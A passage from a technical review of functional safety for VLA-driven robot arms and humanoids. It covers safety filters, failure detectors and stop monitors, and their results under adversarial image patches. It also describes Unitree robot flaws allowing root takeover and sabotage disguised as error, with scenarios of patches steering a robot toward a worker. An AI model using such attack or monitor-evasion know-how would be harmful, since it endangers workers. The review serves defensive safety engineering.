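If each channel fails in 1% of cases ($p = 1\%$) and the failures have no shared causes, both channels fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause ($\beta = 0.1$), both fail together about once in 925 cases. Engineers can estimate $\beta$ for relays and processors from experience and from how the parts are separated, but no one has comparable figures for two neural networks exposed to the same adversarial patch. If $\beta$ is close to 1, the second channel adds almost no protection.

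A prototype from Shanghai shows how separate hardware differs from separate judgement. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a person detector from two inexpensive computer boards. Each board has its own memory, storage and power supply, processes camera images independently and checks the other's voltage and signals. The team aims for Performance Level d (PL d) and Category 3 under ISO 13849. Category 3 requires that no single fault disable the safety function.

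Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the longest delay between image and safety signal was 58 milliseconds, which adds about nine centimetres to the separation distance. The boards detected a hung neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds. They took 2 seconds to report a failed sensor because the team had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time, so protection depends on the other board still having a working view.

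None of these figures is the probability of missing a person, which a worker would most want to know. The design is symmetric, so if both boards run the same network, they will probably miss the same people. The stopping rule, which a language model helped derive from ISO 13849-1, has no separate term for an outstretched arm. Huang and colleagues don't claim certification. Their design deals with random hardware faults, but the detector would still be a learned component inside a safety function and therefore subject to class II requirements.

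### Safety filters for VLA models

Most research on monitors for VLA models uses a program, rather than a certified scanner, to identify what the arm must not touch and correct the model's commands. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented AEGIS, the first such filter to use control barrier functions. A vision-language model names the most dangerous obstacle, a second network finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. The filter encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps them apart. The correction itself takes about a third of a millisecond.

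Hu and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter with π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO simulator with extra obstacles such as milk cartons. They prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids representing them fully enclose both. The arm still collided with something in 31% of runs when the filter controlled both position and rotation. They attribute these collisions to obstacles that the system misidentified, misplaced or measured as too small, and to parts of the arm that the filter ignores.

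Results also vary widely between tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario in the Object set. The paper's own filter ranged from 46% to 100%. Its average was higher, 84% against 75%, but its runs took about 50% more steps. These averages are of limited use to a manufacturer, which has to protect the worker even in the worst task.

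AEGIS detects obstacles only once, at the start of the task, which is dangerous if they move. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a simplified filter of this type the obstacle's exact starting position, then moved the obstacle for a second and a half. The arm collided in 71% of runs on average, only slightly below the 76% without any filter. Their own filter, KNOWS, updates all positions at every step and reduced the rate to 27%.

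KNOWS is fast because it relies on the policy rather than working independently. It identifies the object the arm is supposed to touch from the policy's internal attention, the weights that show which parts of the image the model is using, and treats everything else as an obstacle. Lu and colleagues' patch was designed to draw the model's attention to itself, so one misleading image might corrupt both the movement and the list of things to avoid. The benchmark used moving obstacles but no manipulated images, so nobody knows how KNOWS would respond to such an image.

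Models that output action chunks also complicate filtering, because correcting each action separately can disrupt a movement the model planned as a whole. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) therefore corrects the entire chunk at once, and it steered a real arm around a bottle without abandoning the task.

### Detectors that raise an alarm

Other monitors raise an alarm when the policy seems to be failing, without changing the robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) calculates a failure score from a VLA model's internal signals and compares it with a threshold that changes during the task. It sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores from successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, the probability of a false alarm is at most a chosen value, such as 5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same method and gives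 the same guarantee.

That guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so it protects production more than it protects the worker. At 20 cartons an hour, a limit of 5% allows up to one false alarm an hour, which a company might accept. The guarantee also requires the new run to resemble the earlier ones statistically, and a run with a hostile label on the carton doesn't. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends *SAFE* to images and instructions that differ from the training data, but the designer still has to trade missed failures against false alarms when choosing the threshold.

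A monitor that checks a network's output can inherit that network's errors. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a rule-based monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90% of images. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures caused by rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently classified a person as some other object, such as a statue, and the rule didn't cover that mistake. A laser scanner would have registered an object there regardless of how the detector classified it.

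Wang, Li and Xu (2026) ran the most thorough test under attack in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They noticed that patches which work across many tasks disturb the model's perception of the robot, for instance by making the model respond as if the image contained a second arm. Their detector uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then checks where the model's visual features place it. A large gap triggers an alarm, and the system masks the parts of the image that seem responsible. This is close to what the TR 5469 committee calls analytical redundancy, in which engineers compare measurements with a mathematical model of the machine.

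The detector separated clean from attacked images very well in simulation. Its average AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, was at least 0.95 for every attack on OpenVLA and π0. Patches that evaded detection did little more harm than random noise. On a real arm, the detector detected the patch in all 20 trials, but with so few trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 83%. Even with a high AUROC, false alarms could be frequent. OpenVLA processes more than 20,000 images an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean over 200 false alarms an hour.

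Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that their method doesn't cover attacks that change how the model perceives other objects but not the arm. The method also doesn't detect people. It can make the packing arm more reliable under attack, but a worker would still need the speed and force limits.

An alarm is useful only if the robot then responds sensibly, so *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) supports this with an attack on π0.5 in which an ordinary picture of a robot gripper did more harm than a computed patch. Suppressing the affected internal signals after an alarm helped, but suppressing them all the time reduced success to zero.

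The table compares the tests that report comparable outcomes. The averages for KNOWS give each set of tasks equal weight.

| Monitor | Source of danger | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Fixed obstacles | Collisions in 83% of runs | 31% | Task success rose from 58% to 68% |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Fixed obstacles | Collisions in 82% of runs | 27% | Task success rose from 56% to 69% |
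| KNOWS | Moving obstacles | Collisions in 76% of runs | 27% | Task success stayed at 69% |
| Rule-based monitor (Yang and Wang) | Bad weather, glare, hidden pedestrians | 31 unnoticed failures | 2 unnoticed failures | No false alarms in 100 normal runs |
| Joint-sensor check (Wang, Li and Xu) | Adversarial patch, real arm | 5 of 20 tasks completed | 16 of 20 | In simulation, success without an attack changed by at most 3 points |
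| *Detect and Suppress* | Picture of a gripper, two settings | Success in 30% and 4% of runs | 46% and 34% | Suppression without an alarm reduced success to 0% |

Only the last two monitors in the table faced an attack on the policy's camera, and in both cases the researchers measured completed tasks, not injuries or near misses. The collision rates count contact with household objects, including light touches, so they don't translate directly into dangerous failures per hour. Still, a filter can't replace a safety function at PL d if it lets the arm hit something in more than a quarter of runs even without an attack. Manufacturers can use these filters to reduce how often the certified system has to stop the arm.

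### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can hurt somebody without moving fast, pressing hard or leaving its permitted space. In a pharmacy it might hand over the wrong medicine, and in a kitchen it might tip hot soup over a guest's hand. A scanner can't distinguish one packet of tablets from another, and ISO 13855 excludes protection against heat and ejected fluids. The coverage calculation in the hazard analysis showed that hazards the monitor doesn't cover can easily dominate the total risk.

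Designers can often turn such a hazard into something a simple device can measure, without a neural network that understands the task. The pharmacy could pass every packet through a locked hatch, where an ordinary barcode reader compares it with the prescription. The hatch opens only if they match, so it doesn't matter why the robot picked the wrong packet. In the kitchen, a lid on the cup would help, and so would a safety controller that uses the joint angles to limit the gripper's tilt.

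These solutions work only if someone has listed the hazard, and each new task may need another device. The tilt limit would also prevent the robot from pouring. This is a serious restriction for a machine people buy because it can take on new tasks without new engineering.

Researchers hope to cover the remaining hazards with a second, slower monitor that uses a language model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which a fast geometric filter prevents collisions while the language model translates written safety rules into formal logic. RoboGuard is an example of the slower monitor. A company could write "never hand over a blade first" without programming what that means for every movement.

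The logic may be exact, but it still relies on a learned vision system to recognise the blade, and that system can misread the scene just as the policy can. When Huang and colleagues tried to detect unusual objects in three industrial datasets, the average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one dataset it was 0.45. A monitor of this quality may prevent some accidents, but it can't support an integrity level.

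The objection is therefore stronger in a private kitchen than at the packing table. At the packing table the list of harmful objects is short, and guards, a retractable blade and a restricted range of goods can deal with most of them. In a kitchen the list has no obvious end, and no monitor described here would make an unrated policy acceptable for every task a resident might request.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

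The TR 5469 committee raises the concern that tight limits make AI pointless, because a machine with too narrow an envelope merely behaves like its limiter. This would be a strong argument against using AI to drive a machine close to its physical limits. But a VLA model's main benefit is deciding what to pick up and how to grasp it, which it can do slowly.

How much speed matters depends on the work. Suppose each carton holds ten items and the tray is 60 centimetres from the box. The arm crosses that gap 20 times per carton, or 12 metres, which takes 12 seconds at 1 m/s and 48 seconds at 250 mm/s. At 20 cartons an hour, the arm has three minutes for each carton, so it probably has time for the extra 36 seconds. At 60 cartons an hour it has only one minute, and the company would need a fence or a layout that keeps the worker further away. Speed and separation control can recover some of the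 time by letting the arm move faster when nobody is near, but the worker at the packing table is near most of the time.

Limits can raise or lower task success. AEGIS raised it because, without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its target. KNOWS lowered success on the longest tasks, from 59% to 49% and from 47% to 35% with fixed obstacles, and from 64% to 46% with moving ones.

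Hu and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because a filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy may be unable to continue the task from there. They recommend adding such positions to the training data. A manufacturer could also record all its demonstrations with the certified speed and space limits switched on. The policy would then learn to work within those limits, and engineers could retrain it as often as they liked without changing the monitor that protects the worker.

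## Evidence from a humanoid work cell and from robots in use

Cutting the power stops a fixed arm but makes a walking robot fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how much ordinary protective equipment can do to make such a robot safe. The Siemens team put a Chinese-made humanoid, the Unitree G1, to work in a cell guarded by a light curtain and a safety controller. Engineers can calculate how often the curtain and controller will fail, but nobody has a failure rate for the last step, in which the robot must stop and stay on its feet.

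### The Siemens cell

The G1 walked between two stations along a conveyor, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the side that operators could enter. If a person or the robot broke a beam, or somebody pressed the emergency stop, the safety controller sent the robot a stop message by radio. The message used PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks every message and treats a long gap between messages as a fault. After a stop, the robot was not to move again until an operator reset the system.

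A software controller on the G1's Linux computer received the message and sent the walking policy a halt command. This gave the engineers a standard industrial interface beside the balancing software. But the computer is an ordinary commercial one, so they can't claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for the software controller. The robot also had a laser sensor that stopped it in front of obstacles, but the team left the sensor out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability.

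Ding and colleagues compared their cell with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. The probabilities of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) below are for the reference design, because the team has not yet calculated them for its own equipment.

| Part of the safety function | Reference machine | PFHD of the reference | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency stop button |
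| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller |
| Reaction | Two contactors cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio message, software controller and balancing policy, with no known PFHD |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |

The reference total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, comfortably within performance level (PL) e. The total is the sum of the three values, so if any one of them is unknown, the total is too.

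### A safe state that needs power

Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. A conventional machine needs no energy or computation to stay stopped once a contactor has opened. A humanoid has an active safe state, meaning it stands still only while its sensors, computer, motors and balancing policy all keep working. A software fault can therefore topple it after it has stopped.

An abrupt stop can push the robot beyond what its balancing policy can correct and cause the fall it was meant to prevent. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, so the stopping time depends on when the command arrives.

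The team tentatively compares the halt to stop category 1, but the G1 stays powered to keep its balance, which fits category 2 better. IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow category 2 for an emergency stop, so the emergency stop in this cell would conflict with the standard even if the balancing policy never failed.

### How long the robot takes to stop

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 11 ms | Data sheet |
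| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message arrives | 30 to 39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measured, configured |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms | Measured on video |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds. The slowest values add up to 1.12 seconds if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. However, the watchdog allows up to 192 milliseconds of silence before it forces a stop, and the team describes this limit as the upper bound on transmission time. With 192 milliseconds, the total is 1.27 seconds.

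The difference affects where the light curtain has to stand. The team uses the older separation formula, $S = KT + C$, in which $C$ depends on the smallest object the curtain can detect. SICK's *deTec2 Core* (2023), the manual for the curtain, gives 30 millimetres for the parts used in the cell, so $C = 8 \times (30 - 14) = 128$ millimetres. For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s, the two response times give

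$$S_{1.1} = 1600 \times 1.1 + 128 = 1888 \text{ mm}$$

$$S_{1.27} = 1600 \times 1.27 + 128 = 2160 \text{ mm}$$

A designer who relied on the shorter time would put the curtain 27 centimetres too close. Both distances are measured from the edge of the space the robot can reach, and both exceed the cell's shorter side. About 1.6 metres of the longer distance comes from the robot's reaction, so a faster curtain or controller would hardly shorten it.

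The curtain is also only 1,050 millimetres tall, judging by its part numbers. SICK warns that designers must allow for people reaching over the top, which can require a longer distance. Ding and colleagues' calculation doesn't include this allowance.

Unlike a bolted-down arm, the robot can walk towards the person. At half a metre per second it could cover another 64 centimetres in 1.27 seconds, which would bring the distance to 2.8 metres. The team limits this movement through the robot's permitted waypoints and speed. If a VLA model controlled the robot, an adversarial patch might send it towards the open side, and the curtain would stop it only after it had broken a beam. A low barrier that the robot can't step over would be more dependable than a list of permitted waypoints.

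### Twelve interrupted connections

The team tested radio link failure by switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

Ding and colleagues say that these times match their budget, but the slowest trial took about a tenth of a second too long. The watchdog limit and the stopping time together allow 0.49 to 1.19 seconds. This small excess matters because separation distances depend on the slowest case. If the extra time came from the robot's stop, the full response could take almost 1.4 seconds and the curtain would need to be 2.3 metres away.

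Twelve successes are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a robot that falls in up to 22% of such stops. At one stop an hour, demonstrating PL d would take about three million successful stops in a row, by the earlier calculation.

All four methods interrupted the messages to the robot. None disabled the software that detects the interruption or the balancing policy that responds to it, although these are the parts without a PFHD. If the robot's computer froze while its legs were moving, the watchdog on that computer might freeze too.

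The test plan contained eight scenarios with 20 to 30 trials each, including people entering while the robot walked, picked up the cube or dropped it. The paper reports separate results only for the loss of communication. It leaves false alarms, availability, tolerance of lost messages and stopping distances at different speeds to a later study. Nobody attacked the robot, and no VLA model was involved. An industrial controller ran the task, and the G1's built-in policy moved the legs. The experiment therefore provides evidence about stopping a humanoid, but not about how one behaves when somebody manipulates its camera images.

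### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot that knew when it could stop safely might avoid the situations in which it couldn't. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to make this prediction for a G1 that picks up an object from a conveyor cart and carries it elsewhere. For each state $x$ of the robot, the network estimates

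$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{stable stance within } T_{\max}, \text{ no fall or collision} \mid \text{stop begins in } x)$$

The team recorded states from real and simulated runs, triggered the stop from each one in a simulator and noted the outcome. Most states were of little use for training the network because the stop plainly succeeded. The method therefore samples more densely where earlier versions of the network made mistakes. With 7,339 labelled states, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation. Uniform sampling needed 12,564 states to reach 89.2%.

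| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, selective sampling | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, higher floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Real G1, five new runs | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The simulated tests used different training sets, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. On the real robot, the monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in almost a third of the safe ones.

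In most of the unsafe states in the simulation, the robot's feet were still and its arms hit something on their way back to the default posture, so balance had little to do with the danger. The stop policy doesn't account for the surroundings, so it pulls the arms back even when the hands are inside a cart. About a third of the states in the real data were unsafe, mostly around picking and placing. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever it approached such a state would keep the robot from doing much of its work. Training the stop policy to withdraw the hands the way they came in would probably help more.

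Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, but this doesn't hold for a robot in regular use. In IEC 61508, a failure probability below 1% per demand matches SIL 2 only for safety functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot approached an unsafe state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of these states would fail at about 6,000 times that rate. The 99% figure also comes from a simulator. Three of the Siemens researchers behind the SIL 2 claim also wrote the work-cell study, where they take the more defensible view that such a monitor can't by itself provide a certifiable PFHD.

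A later system is designed on the assumption that some stops will fail. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stop policy for the G1 and two networks that predict whether it will work. If both confidently predict success for five consecutive readings (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to remain standing. Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, which lets the body give way while the joints resist the movement.

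The stop policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops that began from unfamiliar human movements. In a separate set of 16,161 stops, it failed 797 times, and the two networks wrongly approved 31 of those failures. They also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. The check would have cut unexpected falls from 4.9% of stops to 0.2%, but the robot would have deliberately collapsed in 14% of stops, a tradeoff that is worthwhile in an empty cell but not beside a worker.

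Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a real G1. Stops failed in five of 90 trials of the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest. The paper gives conflicting figures for the remaining movement. The team hadn't logged the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the monitor's own readings, which makes the trials a weak check on that monitor. Still, a failure rate of around 5% even for easy movements suggests that the 12 successes at Siemens provide little evidence about rare falls.

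### If the balancing policy relied on cameras

The stop policy of Long and colleagues uses no camera. Its input is 93 numbers describing the direction of gravity, the body's rotation, the joints and the previous command. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a carton, can't change any of these directly, so this design protects the stop from such attacks.

An attacker could still try to put the robot in a state from which it can't stop. In the simulation, stops succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second and became much less reliable between 2 and 3. If a patch caused a VLA model to make the robot walk too fast or lean too far into a cart, the balancing policy would be unable to recover, even with accurate data. Limits on speed and posture would prevent this, but something other than the VLA model has to enforce them, and the G1 has no safety-rated computer to do so.

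A balancing policy that used cameras, for instance to place the robot's feet on stairs, would be far more exposed to adversarial patterns. One pattern could send the robot towards a worker and then make it lose its balance when the light curtain triggered a stop, even though the curtain, the safety controller and the radio link all worked as certified. An adversarial pattern can't affect the brakes of a fixed arm, but this robot relies on its balancing policy to stop safely.

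None of the humanoid studies tested manipulated images, but the G1 in Sun and colleagues' study navigated with three cameras. If the stoppability monitor takes the robot's position from those cameras, manipulated images could give the monitor a false position and cause it to approve a stop that drives an arm into the conveyor.

Developers can avoid most of this by having the robot use cameras only for ordinary walking and not in the stop policy. Without using its cameras, the robot would then have to be able to stop from any position the camera-guided policy might put it in, including halfway up a flight of stairs.

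### Security flaws in robots on sale

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an attack through the camera of a VLA robot in commercial use. The documented weaknesses of robots on sale are more conventional. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of Unitree's four-legged Go2, found weaknesses in places such as the Bluetooth set-up and the debugging ports. These let an attacker take control without deceiving a model.

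The best-known case is UniPwn, published on 20 September 2025 in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025). It affects the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and the same built-in key protected this step on every robot. The software also passed the network name and password to the operating system without checking them, so anyone within Bluetooth range could run commands with full administrator rights. An infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them without any action by a user.

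Makris found the flaw in April 2025, and the researchers contacted Unitree in May. They write that the company showed no meaningful engagement, although their timeline records several replies, including one in July in which Unitree said that fixes would require changes to the whole system "taking quarters or years". AHA!, the security group that catalogued one of the flaws, reports in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that updates available on 7 October 2025 had not fixed it.

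Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also found that the G1 sent data on its battery, joints and software to two outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator. They saw audio and video channels inside the robot but could not confirm that it transmitted recordings. They mention optical attacks on its sensors only when citing earlier work on cars. They also call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that every unit shares the same key. One author works for Alias Robotics, which develops the security software that the paper promotes.

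In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over a G1 EDU, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). One starts over Bluetooth and reaches the computer that controls the robot's walking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the attacker needs neither a password nor a paired device. Unitree had closed a related hole in its cloud service in July, but no firmware release was confirmed to fix either flaw when the article appeared. Other makers may do better. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes large differences between manufacturers and says many people regard Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark.

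The G1 EDU is also the model in the Siemens cell. An intruder who controlled its walking computer could make it ignore the stop message, and the light curtain and safety controller would have no other way to stop it. The same intrusion into a fixed arm's computer would be less dangerous, because the safety controller could still cut the arm's power by opening the contactors.

These flaws also change which attacks on a VLA model are practical. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to alter the image stream, as the pixel attack by Pan and colleagues requires. But that intruder could usually command the motors directly, so altering images would mainly help make sabotage look like an ordinary mistake. A company with such a robot should secure its Bluetooth connection before defending against adversarial stickers.

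A partial remedy is a small safety-rated receiver on the robot, with its own motion sensor, that cuts motor power if the robot is still moving 1.5 seconds after a stop command. The robot would fall, but an intruder could no longer keep it walking. In an enclosed cell, nobody should be close enough for the fall to hurt them, provided the curtain stands further out to allow for the extra time and the length of the falling body. This remedy wouldn't work where people share the floor with the robot.

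### What the certificates cover

Certificates and declared ratings apply to specific protective functions within stated limits, so a robot cell can contain highly rated parts and still have a stop function that has no rating.

| Component | Rating | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SICK deTec2 Core light curtain | PL c, SIL 1 | Detecting an object in the beams and switching off its outputs |
| SICK deTec4 Core light curtain | PL e, SIL 3 | The same kind of function at a higher grade |
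| SICK V300 camera system | PL d, SIL 2 | Monitoring an opening with a camera and a reflective strip |
| Software controller on the G1 | None | – |
| Balancing policy of the G1 | None | – |

The Siemens cell uses the deTec2 Core light curtain. Ding and colleagues describe their external equipment as capable of PL e, but a safety function can't have a higher performance level than its weakest part. The curtain's function therefore reaches PL c at most, regardless of the robot, which is below the PL d that ISO 10218 requires for an arm like the UR5. The mistake is easy to correct, since SICK sells a PL e curtain for the same purpose.

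The deTec2 Core also shows why a low failure rate isn't enough to qualify for a high performance level. Its PFHD of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ is in the range for PL e, but IEC 61496-1, the standard for such sensors, allows type 2 light curtains like this one only up to PL c. Type 2 curtains have a simpler design that relies on periodic self-tests. Even if a manufacturer could establish a PFHD for a balancing policy, that wouldn't be enough either, because the structure and development of the software count too.

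The V300 shows that a camera can be part of a certified protective device. But it only monitors a fixed field bounded by a strip with known properties, and engineers can specify in advance when it must switch off. A VLA model has no comparable specification.

A rating also excludes some hazards. According to SICK's manual, the deTec2 Core can't protect people from parts thrown out of a machine. If a patch made the humanoid throw its cube at an operator, that would not count as a failure of the light curtain under its rating.

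Whole robots differ mainly in whether they can safely lose power. According to Ding and colleagues, the stop function can be certified today, up to PL e, on machines that include fixed arms, collaborative robots and wheeled vehicles. They found no certified way of carrying out the stop on a balancing humanoid, and ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for such robots, is still a draft. No VLA model is known to hold a certificate for a safety function.

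Some manufacturers are trying to close the gap. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes Gene.01, an Italian humanoid with a touch-sensitive skin and safety-critical control systems independent of its AI. Its first tests in a working shipyard are due in early 2027, so it has no operating record yet.

### What a lack of incidents can show

Robotics & Automation News cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If each worked 1,000 hours without a dangerous event, the fleet would accumulate 50 million hours. The calculation used earlier for PL d would then put the rate of such events below 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, within the range for PL e.

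Hardly any of those hours would be relevant to a VLA robot beside a worker. Suppose that a tenth of the humanoids run VLA models, that they spend a tenth of their time near people, and that a tenth of dangerous events become public. With these invented shares, only 50,000 useful hours remain, and the upper limit rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 60 times the ceiling for PL d. The share of time near people may be even less than a tenth. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, a short summary of a magazine article, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, which implies that many still work inside them.

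The record is even less informative about attacks. If nobody has yet tried an adversarial patch on a working robot, its success rate could be anything up to 100%. Similarly, none of the published accounts of UniPwn describes anyone using it to injure a person, but it was a real weakness that gave attackers complete control of several robot models. AHA! rated its exploitation as proof of concept, meaning that a working demonstration existed.

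A successful visual attack might also be mistaken for an ordinary handling error, and the carton with the patch may have been discarded before anyone investigates. Whoever writes the accident report after an arm strikes a worker might not mention the label in front of the camera. Manufacturers can report an attack under the Cyber Resilience Act only if they recognise it as one.

The lack of known cases suggests that visual attacks aren't yet common or conspicuous. A company with a limited budget can reasonably deal first with ordinary handling errors and unprotected Bluetooth connections, but it shouldn't use the lack of known cases to justify lowering a required performance level. To make future records more informative, it could have each robot save the camera images, the model's commands and the arm's actual movements from the last few seconds before every protective stop. Investigators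 could then replay the images with the suspicious label covered and see whether the robot makes the same movement.
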